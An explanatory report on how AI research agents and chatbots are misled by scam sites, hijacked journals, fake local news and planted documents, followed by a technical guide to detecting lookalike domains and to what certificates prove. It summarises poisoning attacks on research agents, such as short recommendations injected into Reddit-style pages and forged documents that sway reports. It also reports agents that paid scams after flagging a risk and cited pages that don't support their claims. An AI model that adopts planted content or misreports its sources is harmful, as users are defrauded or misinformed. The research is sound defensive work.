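A model's memory is a poor source for the right domain. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a test in which the security company asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. Over several rounds, the models gave 97 different domains. The right brand owned 64, 28 were unregistered, parked or empty, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses. An outsider could register some of the unused domains and receive users the models send there.

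Netcraft's figures don't support its conclusion that more than one in three users could end up at a site the brand doesn't own. The company counted each distinct domain once, so a bank's real domain added only one to the total even if the models gave it many times, and each different wrong domain added one as well. The share of wrong answers may therefore have been much lower than 34%. Netcraft also sells services for finding and removing phishing sites, so it has an interest in the more alarming interpretation.

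Credit unions and regional banks fared worse than global brands, and Netcraft attributes this to their rarity in training data. The niche and local-language journals that hijackers favour are probably rare in training data too.

Searching the web doesn't always solve the problem. Netcraft also saw Perplexity, which searches the web, answer a question about the Wells Fargo login page with a fake page on Google Sites, a free service where anyone can build a page. The bank's real site appeared further down. This is a single case, but it matches the trusted-host impersonation described earlier.

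### Fraudulent websites

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on whole websites. The researchers rebuilt 363 reported scam sites, including fake shops, investment schemes and pages posing as known brands, so that agents could use them without risking real money. They also built 53 legitimate sites in the same way. Each agent started on a site with an ordinary request, such as buying an online course, and was counted as deceived if it took the final step, for instance by paying or entering a password. The researchers ran six models for a total of 2,262 episodes on the scam sites. In separate runs, they asked the same models directly whether each site was legitimate or a scam.

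| Model | Deceived during a task | Deceived by brand or authority impersonation | Recognised scam sites when asked | Called legitimate sites scams when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 10% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 11% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 11% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 14% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 13% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 23% | 98% | 6% |

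The agents identified 97% of the scam sites when asked directly, but during tasks they stopped and warned the user in only 75% of episodes. They also recognised 95% of the sites that had deceived them, so an inability to recognise scams didn't cause most failures. In 220 of the 492 episodes where a scam succeeded, the agent mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. For example, one agent questioned a rental deposit to a private individual and then paid it. Agents that continued after voicing a concern usually gave the user's request as their reason.

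Asking an agent directly whether something is a scam hints that it might be. Wu and colleagues note that the two sets of runs used different instructions, so an agent that recognised a scam when asked may not have noticed it while shopping.

*ScamWorld* also tested a much smaller hint, a sentence added to the user's request warning that some websites may be scams and telling the agent to check before paying or sharing details. In the three models tested, deception fell by 24 percentage points, while completed tasks on legitimate sites fell by 3 points. A developer could easily give a research agent a similar warning about forged publishers, though *ScamWorld* didn't test one.

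The address made little difference to the agents' decisions. Hiding it raised the deception rate by 2 points, and only 3.2% of the agents' warnings relied on the address alone. The agents mostly noticed problems in the text, such as an investment that promised an 8000% return. The researchers made sure every scam site displayed a telltale sign before the final step, adding one where the original site had none.

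A journal clone with copied text may display no such sign. The address is then the main clue, and these agents paid little attention to it. Checking a publisher's identity usually requires consulting other websites, but neither Kimi K3 nor Qwen3.8 Flash did so in 100 episodes, even when the researchers allowed it.

Sites that posed as a known brand or authority deceived every model less often than scam sites in general. Sites with an invented brand and a plausible matching domain were more likely to succeed, with about 2.4 times the odds. If the same pattern holds for publishers as for shops, invented outlets will be harder to spot than clones. It is far from certain that it does, and the six models don't include the strongest ones from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

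### Hijacked journals

In *Benchmarking AI chatbots*, Hegedűs, Dadkhah and Dávid (2025) tested seven chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Qwen, Perplexity and Claude) on 31 hijacked medical journals and the genuine journals they imitated. The researchers asked for general information about hijacked journals, then asked the chatbots to identify hijacked sites and verify legitimate ones.

Hegedűs and colleagues found that the chatbots they tested could explain what a hijacked journal is but couldn't reliably identify either the hijacked journals or the real ones. Copilot did best but still made mistakes. The researchers warn that chatbots may inadvertently promote hijacked journals.

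Ten of the 31 hijacked journals were newly discovered, so a chatbot is unlikely to have been trained on a published list of fakes that names them. This makes the test harder to pass from memory.

This result is very different from that of *ScamWorld*, where models identified nearly every fraudulent site when asked directly. Part of the gap may be due to older models, since the journal test dates from early 2025. But the tasks also differ. A model can work out by reasoning alone that an 8000% return is a fraud, but it needs a record of a medical journal's real domain to tell which of two plausible addresses belongs to the journal. A stronger model may do no better without that record.

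### What one false source does to an answer

A forged page does little harm if the agent compares it with better sources and discards it. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested whether agents make such comparisons. They generated four artificial webs, with 15,476 articles on 77 sites, about invented organisations and events so that a model couldn't answer from memory. The agents could search and read almost without limit. In half of the runs, the researchers put one false article at the top of the first set of search results, with made-up details, such as statistics or studies, that contradicted the truthful articles.

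With the false article present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and that of o3, an older OpenAI model, fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. The agents hardly changed how they worked. GPT-5 averaged 6.6 tool calls per question with the false article and 6.5 without it, and the models remained confident in their wrong answers. People who used the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. The human test used a small sample from one of the four webs, but it shows that the other articles contained enough evidence to reject the false one.

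The experiment measures how readily the agent believes a false article, not how well it recognises an impostor. The article didn't claim to come from a publisher the agent knew, and an artificial web has no familiar publishers to imitate. The experiment also tested GPT-5, which is more than a year old.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, found a similar weakness in newer models working on realistic research tasks. For each of 100 tasks, they set a false conclusion and used their MisKnow-Agent system to generate documents supporting it. They added these documents to the material that two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, could retrieve, and tested each agent with three models. None of the reports adopted the false conclusion without the false documents, but an average of 54.7% did when a single one was added.

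Five models with access to search first examined each document separately, and the researchers kept only those that all five judged misleading. The agents that adopted the false conclusions ran on three of these same models. As in *ScamWorld*, a model that can identify a problem when that is its only task may miss it while doing something else.

The researchers also varied how authoritative each document's source appeared. With three false documents per task, the open-source agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the source seemed highly authoritative, 57.7% when it seemed moderately so and 46.2% when it had little authority. The rates for Google's Gemini Deep Research fell much more sharply, from 54% to 46% to 8%. The open-source agents also adopted 61.0% of false conclusions from documents that looked like research papers, but 37.5% from those that looked like social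 media posts.

A model generated the source names, with a set of institutions for each level of authority. The experiment therefore shows the effect of claimed authority, and its sources resemble invented outlets more than clones of real publishers.

The figures give a rough idea of how much an authenticity check could help. If a check removed a document's false authority and the agent then treated it like one from a minor source, the open-source agents' adoption rate would fall by about 15 percentage points, which would still leave nearly half of their reports wrong. Gemini's rate would fall by 46 points. The systems are only loosely comparable because the researchers couldn't alter Gemini's web search. They supplied the documents through its interface for local sources instead, and Gemini may treat such material differently from a page it finds online.

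A forged source can mislead an agent without ranking first. Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents rely too much on the top result, but they tested only that position. Zhu and colleagues compared several positions and found almost no difference: agents adopted the false conclusion 66.2% of the time when the documents were near the front of the results and 64.5% when they were near the back. Timing mattered much more. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the false material was present from the start, and in 85.5% when it arrived just before they wrote the final text. A source found late therefore needs checking at least as much as one from the first search.

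Instructions to verify sources helped only partly. The researchers told DeerFlow to treat everything it retrieved as unverified and had another agent check the finished report claim by claim. Together, the two measures reduced the adoption rate from 60–76% to 15–62%, depending on the model.

An attacker may not need their own page. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied pages that anyone can add to, such as Reddit threads. Across 176 questions, such pages made up 17% to 23% of what three open-source research agents retrieved, and the same few pages kept appearing for related questions. The researchers intercepted the search results on their way to the agent and added about 13 words recommending something fictitious. In one example, the agent's report called a fictitious Mexican restaurant near Austin "highly recommended".

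When the search returned the altered text, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the fictitious item. The overall rate was lower because the search didn't always return it. Co-STORM, the most susceptible of the three agents, received the altered text in about 61% of its runs and mentioned the item in 31% of all runs. The subject also mattered, as agents readily repeated a recommendation for an unknown roadside assistance company but were more sceptical about an unknown cryptocurrency.

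All three agents used GPT-4o-mini. Zhang and colleagues didn't attack commercial services, because that would have meant planting false text on the live web. They did count what those services cite, and the services' exposure to such text seems to vary widely. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's equivalent.

This attack involves no impersonation. A Reddit user really did write the comment in a Reddit thread, so an agent that checked the page's origin would find nothing wrong. The agent could still limit the damage by attributing the recommendation to an anonymous commenter and giving it no more weight than any other anonymous comment.

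### Invented local news in ChatGPT's answers

Outside the laboratory, a widely used AI service has cited at least one network of invented news outlets. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes an NPR investigation shortly before the US midterm elections. NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th congressional district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, said he had the most detailed published plan, and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, a website in the network.

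The *Beacon*'s source code describes it as an outlet reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan. It had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. NPR found ten such sites, each promoting one Democrat in a competitive House race. The security firm VisionHeight identified a group of 37 sites, including these ten, that promote mostly Democrats for offices at every level. NPR couldn't establish who runs the sites. The House Democrats' campaign arm and one of the promoted candidates denied involvement.

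Like other invented outlets, the *Beacon* would have passed the checks on origin. But its archive showed that it was fake, because the supposed local newspaper had covered nothing except one politician. An agent could have noticed this only if it had looked beyond the article it was citing.

Huo reports that Google's products didn't promote the sites, so a large service can keep such outlets out of its answers. The comparison with ChatGPT doesn't show whether the difference came from Google's search ranking, its models or something else.

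Chatbots seem to cope better with foreign propaganda. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. They put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, other chatbots and the largest search engines. NPR concluded that the chatbots did "surprisingly well".

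Chatbots did worse two years earlier. In 2024 NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false stories from a Russian-linked network of 167 websites posing as local news outlets. The chatbots repeated the stories in a third of their responses. The two tests used different questions, so comparing them doesn't measure the improvement exactly. Both also used stories that fact-checkers had already examined. A chatbot that searches for a prominent Russian fabrication may find a published rebuttal, but it is much less likely to find one for a website in Kalamazoo with 16 stories.

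### What a working link proves

A citation may link to a working, relevant page that doesn't support the claim. For *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports on research questions, then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant to the claim, and whether it supported the claim's facts. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, as judged by a model.

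More searching made unsupported claims more common. When the researchers raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of its claims that were supported fell from 79% to 17%. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell less, from 80% to 58%. The links worked and the pages stayed relevant at every limit, so a reader who checked only those two things wouldn't have noticed the decline.

None of the three checks verifies who published the page, so a hijacked journal can pass them all. The link check may favour the impostor, because Onweller and colleagues count a link as failed if the site blocks access. A genuine journal behind a paywall can therefore fail, while a clone that lets anyone read its papers passes.

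## Lookalike domain names and how they are detected

An agent that knows a publisher's real domain, such as `northmoor.example`, can check whether it matches the registrable domain of any address it finds. Imitations and unrelated sites both fail this check, so telling them apart requires measuring how similar the names are. The right measure depends on how the impostor altered the name.

### Five ways to imitate a name

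Researchers have studied misspellings the longest, usually under the name typosquatting. Agten, Joosen and colleagues (2015), in *Seven Months' Worth of Mistakes*, generated them from five errors in typing an address like `www.example.com`: forgetting the first dot (`wwwexample.com`), dropping a letter (`exmple.com`), swapping two adjacent letters (`examlpe.com`), hitting a neighbouring key (`ezample.com`) and doubling a letter (`exaample.com`).

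An impostor can also add a word to the real name, as in `youtube-login.com`. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Kintis, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2017) calls this combosquatting. People don't add a word like "-login" by accident, so the impostor has to attract visitors through messages, advertisements or search results. Research agents follow search results but don't mistype addresses, so added words are probably a bigger risk for them than misspellings.

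Some lookalike domains keep the publisher's name and change only the ending, such as the Doppelganger campaign's `spiegel.ltd` and `cjebm.net`, the address of a cloned medical journal. Price seems to influence which ending attackers choose. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) examined domains that attackers had registered to imitate the US Postal Service, which uses ".com". About 41% of them ended in ".top", where a name cost as little as $1.

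Lookalike characters usually come from another alphabet. With a Greek beta, for instance, `ebay.com` becomes `eβay.com`.

An impostor can put a trusted name in a subdomain. Roberts, Goldschlag and colleagues (2019) call this target embedding in *You Are Who You Appear to Be* and give the example `apple.com-signin.id`. The hyphen makes `apple.com` look like the domain, but the registrable domain is `com-signin.id`, and `apple` is a subdomain of it.

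### Checking one address by hand

Suppose an agent searching for the Northmoor Institute's groundwater survey finds this address:

`northmoor.example.xn--nrthrnoor-02h.example/groundwater-survey`

The agent already knows that the institute publishes at `northmoor.example`. A program can compare the two in five steps.

1. **Reduce the address to its registrable domain.** The program discards the path, finds the public suffix and keeps one label in front of it. That leaves `xn--nrthrnoor-02h.example`, which is not the institute's domain. The remaining steps test whether it is an imitation.

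2. **Convert internationalised names.** The prefix "xn--" marks Punycode, an encoding that represents other scripts with plain letters, digits and hyphens. The plain letters of the name come first, and `02h` encodes the missing character and its position. The decoded name is `nоrthrnoor`, in which the second letter is a Cyrillic "о".

3. **Map confusable characters to a common form.** The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for digital text, specifies an algorithm that turns a name into a "skeleton". Docs.rs' *simd-normalizer 0.1.1*, the documentation of a program that implements it, gives the formula `skeleton(input) = NFD(confusable_map(NFD(input)))`. NFD splits an accented character into a letter and an accent, and the map replaces each character with a standard lookalike. Here the Cyrillic "о" becomes a Latin "o". The map also turns "m" into "rn", so the skeleton of the real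 name, `northmoor`, is `northrnoor`. The suspect name has the same skeleton.

4. **Compute the edit distance.** This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbouring letters that turns one name into another. The distance between the two skeletons is zero. Without step 3 it would have been three, with one edit for the Cyrillic letter and two to turn "m" into "rn". Without step 2 as well, it would have been ten.

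5. **Search for embedded names.** The program looks for `northmoor.example` in the whole host name and finds it in the subdomain, so this address combines two disguises. Roberts and colleagues count such a match only if the name is at the start of the address or follows a dot or hyphen, and if another dot or hyphen comes after it. A separate search for `northmoor` inside the registrable domain catches added words.

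The order of the steps matters because each comparison needs the output of an earlier step. Punycode alone isn't a sign of fraud, since a Bulgarian journal with a Cyrillic domain name would use it too. Accents remain after step 3, so `ápple.com` and `apple.com` have different skeletons, but step 4 finds them only one edit apart.

The next table shows the edit distance for one example of each type, comparing only the label before the public suffix. In the example with a changed ending, the new ending is "test", which is also reserved.

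| Type | Example | Edits from `northmoor` | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | `northmor.example` | 1 | Edit distance |
| Lookalike characters | `nоrthrnoor.example` | 3 | Skeleton |
| Changed ending | `northmoor.test` | 0 | Same name, different suffix |
| Added word | `northmoor-survey.example` | 7 | Search in the registrable domain |
| Name in subdomain | `northmoor.example.filehost.example` | 7 | Search in the whole host name |

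Edit distance misses lookalikes that add words or put the publisher's name in a subdomain, and an edit limit high enough to catch them would also flag many unrelated sites. For example, `northmoor-survey` is seven edits from `northmoor`, but so is `filehost`. If a lookalike changes only the domain ending, a program that compares just the labels before the ending finds an exact match and may accept the site as genuine.

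Short names cause false alarms even with a limit of one edit, because names such as BBC and ABC are only one letter apart. Searching for names embedded in longer domains also causes false alarms. Kintis and colleagues left AT&T out of their study because "att" occurs in "attorney", and Cisco because "cisco" occurs in "sanfrancisco". The journal *Nature* would have the same problem, since "signature" contains its name.

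### What the measurements show

Agten and colleagues took the 500 most popular websites of April 2013, generated 28,179 misspellings of their domain names, and visited those addresses every day for seven months. Of the 500 sites, 477 had at least one misspelling that the researchers classed as malicious for a week or more. But they used "malicious" broadly. About half of the pages they collected from the misspelt addresses only showed advertisements, and 2.4% were scams. Nearly 5% came from legitimate sites whose names happened to resemble a more popular one.

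An impostor can add any words to a trademark, so Kintis and colleagues couldn't list the possible domains in advance. They instead searched 468 billion DNS records, collected over almost six years, for 268 trademarks popular in the United States. They found 2.7 million domains with added words. On a typical day, about 100 times as many of these domains were active as misspelled ones. Only 21,173 of the 2.7 million appeared in the researchers' collections of known abuse. Almost 60% of the abusive domains were visible in DNS data for more than 1,000 days, though a name can remain visible after someone has disabled the harmful site.

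Roberts and colleagues searched for trusted names in the subdomains of host names from 1.5 billion website certificates collected up to May 2019. After removing cases where the same organisation seemed to control both the embedded domain and the registrable one, they found 256,045 host names imitating 7,581 of the 100,000 most popular sites.

They also counted three types of lookalike domain for the same 407 popular sites and checked those domains against Google Safe Browsing, a list of dangerous sites.

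| Type | Host names found | Flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Added word | 1,134,106 | 1.3% |
| Misspelling | 225,985 | 0.7% |
| Name in subdomain | 125,199 | 6.2% |

Added words were again the most common, but by a factor of five rather than 100. The two studies used different data and slightly different rules for misspellings, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Safe Browsing misses many bad sites and may never have examined some of these domains. Even so, given the low percentages, a resemblance is a reason to check further, not proof of fraud.

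The same researchers asked 244 people whether various addresses belonged to a named organisation. The participants misjudged 29% of the addresses that put the organisation's real name in a subdomain, 19% of those that added a word to the name and 13% of those that misspelled it. By contrast, the AI auditor described earlier, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, was best at rejecting the subdomain addresses and worst at rejecting the misspelled ones. A person who reviews an agent's sources may therefore catch some of its mistakes but add others.

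In *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) collected 1.52 million domains that first appeared on VirusTotal, a service that combines many security scanners, between January and May 2026. At least five scanners had flagged each one. They estimated that attackers had registered 89% of the domains and had broken into legitimate sites to get the rest. Of the domains registered by attackers, 8.4% contained the name of a popular site.

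That percentage is only a rough guide to impersonation. The search required an exact name, so it would have missed most misspellings, and it also produced false matches. Logitech came second among the imitated brands, with 5,900 domains, because the researchers searched for "logi", from the company's address `logi.com`. Many of those domains probably just contained the word "login".

All four studies started from lists of popular sites or trademarks. A niche journal would be absent from nearly all of these lists, and none of the studies measured how often impostors imitate small publishers.

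### What registration records show

A domain's registration record can include its creation and expiry dates, the registrar that sold it, its name servers and owner. An agent can look up the record through WHOIS or through RDAP, its successor since 2015, which returns the data in a consistent format that is easier for programs to read.

The owner's identity would be the most useful detail, but many honest publishers hide it, and European data protection law has led registrars to withhold personal details. Dates can also be hard to get. Lim and colleagues found them in WHOIS or RDAP for only 62% of 690,502 phishing domains.

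The registrar's name is weak evidence that a domain belongs to an impostor. In Mashood and Nabeel's data, four registrars had sold over 36% of the attackers' domains. The researchers didn't count how many legitimate domains the same registrars sell, so the figure doesn't show that a domain from one of them is more likely to belong to an impostor.

Domain age looks more promising. Half of the attackers' domains were at most 60 days old when they first appeared on VirusTotal, and 90% were at most 403 days old. But Mashood and Nabeel assumed that any domain at least three years old was a legitimate site that someone had hacked. They acknowledge that this may exclude domains that attackers deliberately left to age, so we can't tell from these figures how common such domains are.

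A lookalike domain's age at detection also depends on how quickly somebody notices it. In data from Lim and colleagues, domains imitating the US Postal Service reached a blocklist after a median of 1.4 days, compared with 440 days for those imitating Microsoft. A clone of an obscure journal could easily go undetected for longer.

An impostor can buy an old name instead of waiting for a new one to age, as the hijackers of the journal *Cithara* apparently did. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025), a study of scam text messages, describes another case, `uk-delivery.com`, which first appeared in 2014 and has probably changed hands several times since.

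An agent that rejected every domain younger than 403 days would exclude every honest new publisher for its first 13 months, along with any established publisher that had just moved to a new domain. It would still accept impostors who registered a domain and waited that long to use it. Domain age is more useful when it contradicts a claim on the page, such as an archive that supposedly went online ten years before the domain existed. Even then, a journal may have moved its archive from an older site.

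### Getting a lookalike removed

If a publisher reports a clone, the hosting company can remove the pages, the registrar can suspend the domain, and browsers and search engines can warn people or stop listing the site. The impostor can still start again under another domain name.

Swindells (2025), who manages research integrity at the academic publisher Emerald, reports in *Coarse phishing with Emerald* that impostors have copied the publisher's website and branding. They have also cloned a closed book series, using its real ISSN and the name of its dead editor. Emerald usually learns of a scam when an author who has paid asks when the article will appear. It receives about one such complaint a week, though many of these scams take place entirely on WhatsApp or Telegram and involve no website.

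When a site copies its brand or content, Emerald collects evidence and reports the site to browsers, search engines, email providers, the host or registrar and, where appropriate, national cybersecurity authorities. One recent clone had links to Iceland but gave customers details for a bank account in Kazakhstan. Swindells calls attempts to close such sites "time-consuming and often futile". Emerald has also worked to make its official site the first search result for its name. This may help agents more than removals do, because it affects what they find while a clone is still online.

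Lim and colleagues found that phishing domains stayed online for an average of 11.5 days after appearing on a blocklist, and that those with misspelt or visually similar names stayed online for an average of 23 days. In the study of text message scams, 66% of the domains were still active after 100 days.

If the registrar won't act, a trademark owner can use the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), which covers ".com" and many other endings. The owner must prove that the domain is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. One or three panellists decide the case, and they can transfer or cancel the domain but can't award damages.

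Trademark owners nearly always win the cases that reach a decision. Domain Name Wire's *UDRP decisions up 10 in Q3* (2025) reports that panels ordered a transfer in 93.3% of decisions in the third quarter of 2025. GigaLaw's *Domain Names in UDRP Cases Spike 41%* points out that cancellation is a weaker remedy than transfer because anyone, including the same impostor, can register the name afterwards.

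UDRP panels issued 8,476 decisions in 2025, according to Domain Name Wire's *UDRP cybersquatting decisions fall in 2025* (2026). The caseload is growing. GigaLaw counted 2,324 decisions covering 3,349 domains in the second quarter of 2026, according to *UDRP decisions are up 11.9%. Is anyone watching your domain's back?* by the registrar 101domain. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the largest UDRP provider, also handles disputes under many national domain endings. It took over administering ".uk" cases on 7 July 2026, according to the legal blog NIPC Branding (2026).

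UDRP decisions still cover few domains compared with the number of lookalikes. Mashood and Nabeel found 114,034 attackers' domains containing a popular name in five months, roughly 20 times as many per month as UDRP decisions covered. Their count includes false matches, but too few to explain the difference. The procedure also doesn't suit some journals. A journal that has closed may have nobody to file a complaint, and an impostor who puts the trusted name in a subdomain may have registered a domain that doesn't resemble that name.

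Publishers can register lookalike domains before anyone else does, but only 156 of the 500 popular sites studied by Agten and colleagues had done so. Each site has about 56 possible misspellings under the study's five rules, while adding words to a name allows an unlimited number of lookalikes. The choice of domain endings, such as .com, is also about to grow. WIPO expected ICANN to accept applications for new endings between April and August 2026.

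### Detecting bad names or accepting good ones

Every method of detecting lookalikes needs a list of real names to compare against. An agent with such a list can first check for an exact match, which excludes all five types of lookalike, including those with added words that nobody has thought of yet. It can then use resemblance checks to sort the addresses that don't match. An address that closely resembles a listed publisher's is suspicious, while one that resembles nothing on the list is just unknown.

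Accepting only domain names on an approved list also blocks invented outlets, which resemblance checks can't find, but it rejects every honest publisher that isn't on the list. Neither approach detects when someone else has taken over a publisher's real domain.

The list is harder to compile because many large publishers use several domains. Springer Nature publishes at `springer.com`, `nature.com` and `biomedcentral.com`. Elsevier's articles are at `sciencedirect.com`, which doesn't resemble `elsevier.com`. Some genuine domains also look like imitations. *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) reports that Google owns `google-web.com`, for example.

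That paper tests whether models can tell which domains belong to a brand. For 36 brands that phishers often imitate, the researchers collected up to 50 domains that each brand owned and up to 50 that it didn't. Working from memory, four Gemini and Claude models each recognised at most 26% of the brands' own domains. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 could look up WHOIS records, it recognised 79% and accepted almost none of the domains that the brands didn't own.

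The test is biased towards WHOIS because the researchers had used the same kind of records to decide which domains the brands owned. Small publishers with hidden registration details would probably do worse. Still, the result suggests that a visible owner can justify adding a domain to the list, and that a missing owner shouldn't count against the domain.

An agent can also confirm an extra domain by finding a link to it on the publisher's known site. Emerald, for example, accepts submissions through ScholarOne, an outside service, and tells authors to reach it only from Emerald's own website. A link from the extra domain to the publisher's site does not confirm the domain, since Doppelganger's clones were full of links to the newspapers they copied.

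## What website certificates and certificate transparency prove

The organisation that issues a website certificate usually checks only that the applicant controls the domain name, so an impostor who registers a lookalike domain such as `northmoor-survey.example` can get a valid certificate for it.

### What the issuer checks

Certificate authorities sign website certificates. To get one, an impostor's server generates a private key and a matching public key, then sends the public key and the domain name to an authority. The authority replies with a challenge, such as putting a random string at a particular address on the site or in the domain's DNS records. If the authority finds the string there, it signs the certificate. Software can handle all of this, and Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, charges nothing. The authority doesn't check who the applicant is or whether the domain name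 resembles someone else's.

This procedure is called domain validation. Certificates issued this way made up 96.8% of those in public logs in the first quarter of 2026, according to *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), a report by the data company TechnologyChecker.io.

Captured addresses pass the same test, since whoever has taken over an expired domain or an abandoned subdomain can put the authority's string there.

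Once a server has proved that it holds the private key, the connecting machine checks a chain of signatures. An authority usually signs a website's certificate with the key of an intermediate certificate, which is itself signed with the key of a root certificate. The machine has a list of trusted roots, called its root store. If the chain leads to one of them, the dates are valid and the domain name matches, the machine has reached a server whose operator could prove control of the name.

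The proof can also go out of date, because the authority checked control of the domain on a particular day. If a domain changes hands, the former holder may still have a valid certificate for it. Since March 2026, the industry's rules have limited new certificates to 200 days. The limit falls to 100 days in 2027 and 47 days in 2029, which will shorten the time a former holder's certificate can remain valid.

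### Certificates that name an organisation

Some certificates also name a legal entity. For example, the certificate for the public DNS resolver run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, names "Cloudflare, Inc." in San Francisco. Before issuing the strictest kind, called an extended validation certificate, the certificate authority checks the applicant against official records, which provides direct evidence about who owns the domain name.

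Browsers used to display the entity's name beside the address, but in 2019 Chrome and Firefox moved it to a panel that opens when the user clicks. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues had tested the display in a large field experiment in Chrome, reported in *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), and found that most measures of user behavior stayed the same when the name was removed. They also surveyed people about 14 variations on how browsers show names and addresses, and none significantly improved their understanding of who ran a login page.

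These findings concern people who overlook a label, which a program can read every time. Agents face two other problems. First, company names aren't unique. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained an extended-validation certificate in that name, though his company was not the well-known payments firm. Second, a journal is rarely a legal entity, so its certificate would name the society or company that runs the site, and the agent would already need to know how the two are connected.

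Extended validation certificates are also rare. *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* counts only 188,610 in the first quarter of 2026, about one in 58,000 log entries. An agent that required one would reject almost every genuine publisher.

The European Union has its own version, the qualified website authentication certificate. Government-supervised authorities issue it after verifying a legal entity. A 2024 revision of EU law requires browsers to recognise these certificates and show users the identity in them. Adoption has been slow. In *Waiting for Static CT Logs*, Ristić (September 2025) noted only "some movement", along with two technical standards for issuing the certificates and using them in browsers. The display requirement applies to browsers, so a fetch tool that passes bare text to an agent may discard the identity.

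### How the public logs work

In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Until then, a domain's holder had no dependable way to learn that an authority somewhere had issued a certificate for the domain to a stranger. Certificate transparency, the system of public append-only logs that followed, works like this:

1. The authority prepares a draft, called a precertificate, and submits it to several logs.
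2. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to include the entry. In the original design the log had a fixed period to do so, usually 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate and signs it. Many browsers reject a certificate without timestamps from at least two logs.
4. Each log adds the entry to a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses all its entries into one short value, and signs that value.
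5. Monitors, which anyone can run, read the new entries and look for names they care about.

The tree lets outsiders catch a log that drops or alters an entry. It depends on a hash function, which turns any data into a short value of fixed length. Real logs use a function for which nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same result. A toy version, using numbers below 100, combines two values by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the products and keeping the last two digits.

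Suppose a log contains four certificates, A, B, C and D, whose hashes are 12, 45, 31 and 68.

| Part of the tree | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351 | 51 |
| C and D | 3 × 31 + 7 × 68 = 569 | 69 |
| Root | 3 × 51 + 7 × 69 = 636 | 36 |

The log signs the root, 36. Someone who holds certificate C can check whether it is in the log by asking for an inclusion proof. The log supplies two values, 68 (the hash of D) and 51 (the value for A and B). The person hashes C to get 31, combines it with 68 to get 69, then combines 51 with 69 to get 36, which matches the signed root. With a real hash function, a log couldn't find values that combine with the hash of a missing certificate to produce the signed root.

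The proof grows by only one hash each time the tree doubles in size. The Nimbus2026 log had about 5.5 billion entries when Cloudflare reported on it, so a proof for any of them would contain at most 33 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only added entries since an earlier date. Before D arrived, the tree had three certificates and its root was 70, the last two digits of 3 × 51 + 7 × 31 = 370. A monitor that kept that root requests a proof connecting it to the new one, and the log supplies 51, 31 and 68. From these, the monitor can calculate both roots. Suppose the log's operator had secretly replaced A with a certificate whose hash is 13. The value for the first pair would change from 51 to 54, and the new root would be 45. The log would have to supply 54 to produce that new root, but the monitor would then calculate an old root of 79, which doesn't match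 the 70 it kept.

### What the logs guarantee

If a client accepts only certificates with timestamps from the logs, and the log operators publish those certificates as promised, anyone can discover every certificate that the client accepts. The logs don't stop an authority from issuing a certificate to an impostor, who can use it immediately. It remains usable until someone notices the log entry, the authority revokes the certificate and the client learns of the revocation.

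A certificate is misissued only if the authority breaks the rules, for example by not checking that the applicant controls the domain. The certificate for `northmoor-survey.example` is correctly issued because its applicant controlled that domain. The Northmoor Institute can find the certificate in the logs, but the authority has no mistake to correct.

A dishonest log operator could also show one tree to the public and another to its victims. The log's signatures on two contradictory roots would prove the fraud if readers compared the roots they received.

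### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public resolver at 1.1.1.1 that translates domain names into numerical addresses for millions of devices. Some devices connect to it over an encrypted channel and expect a certificate for that address. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 such certificates without Cloudflare's permission between February 2024 and August 2025.

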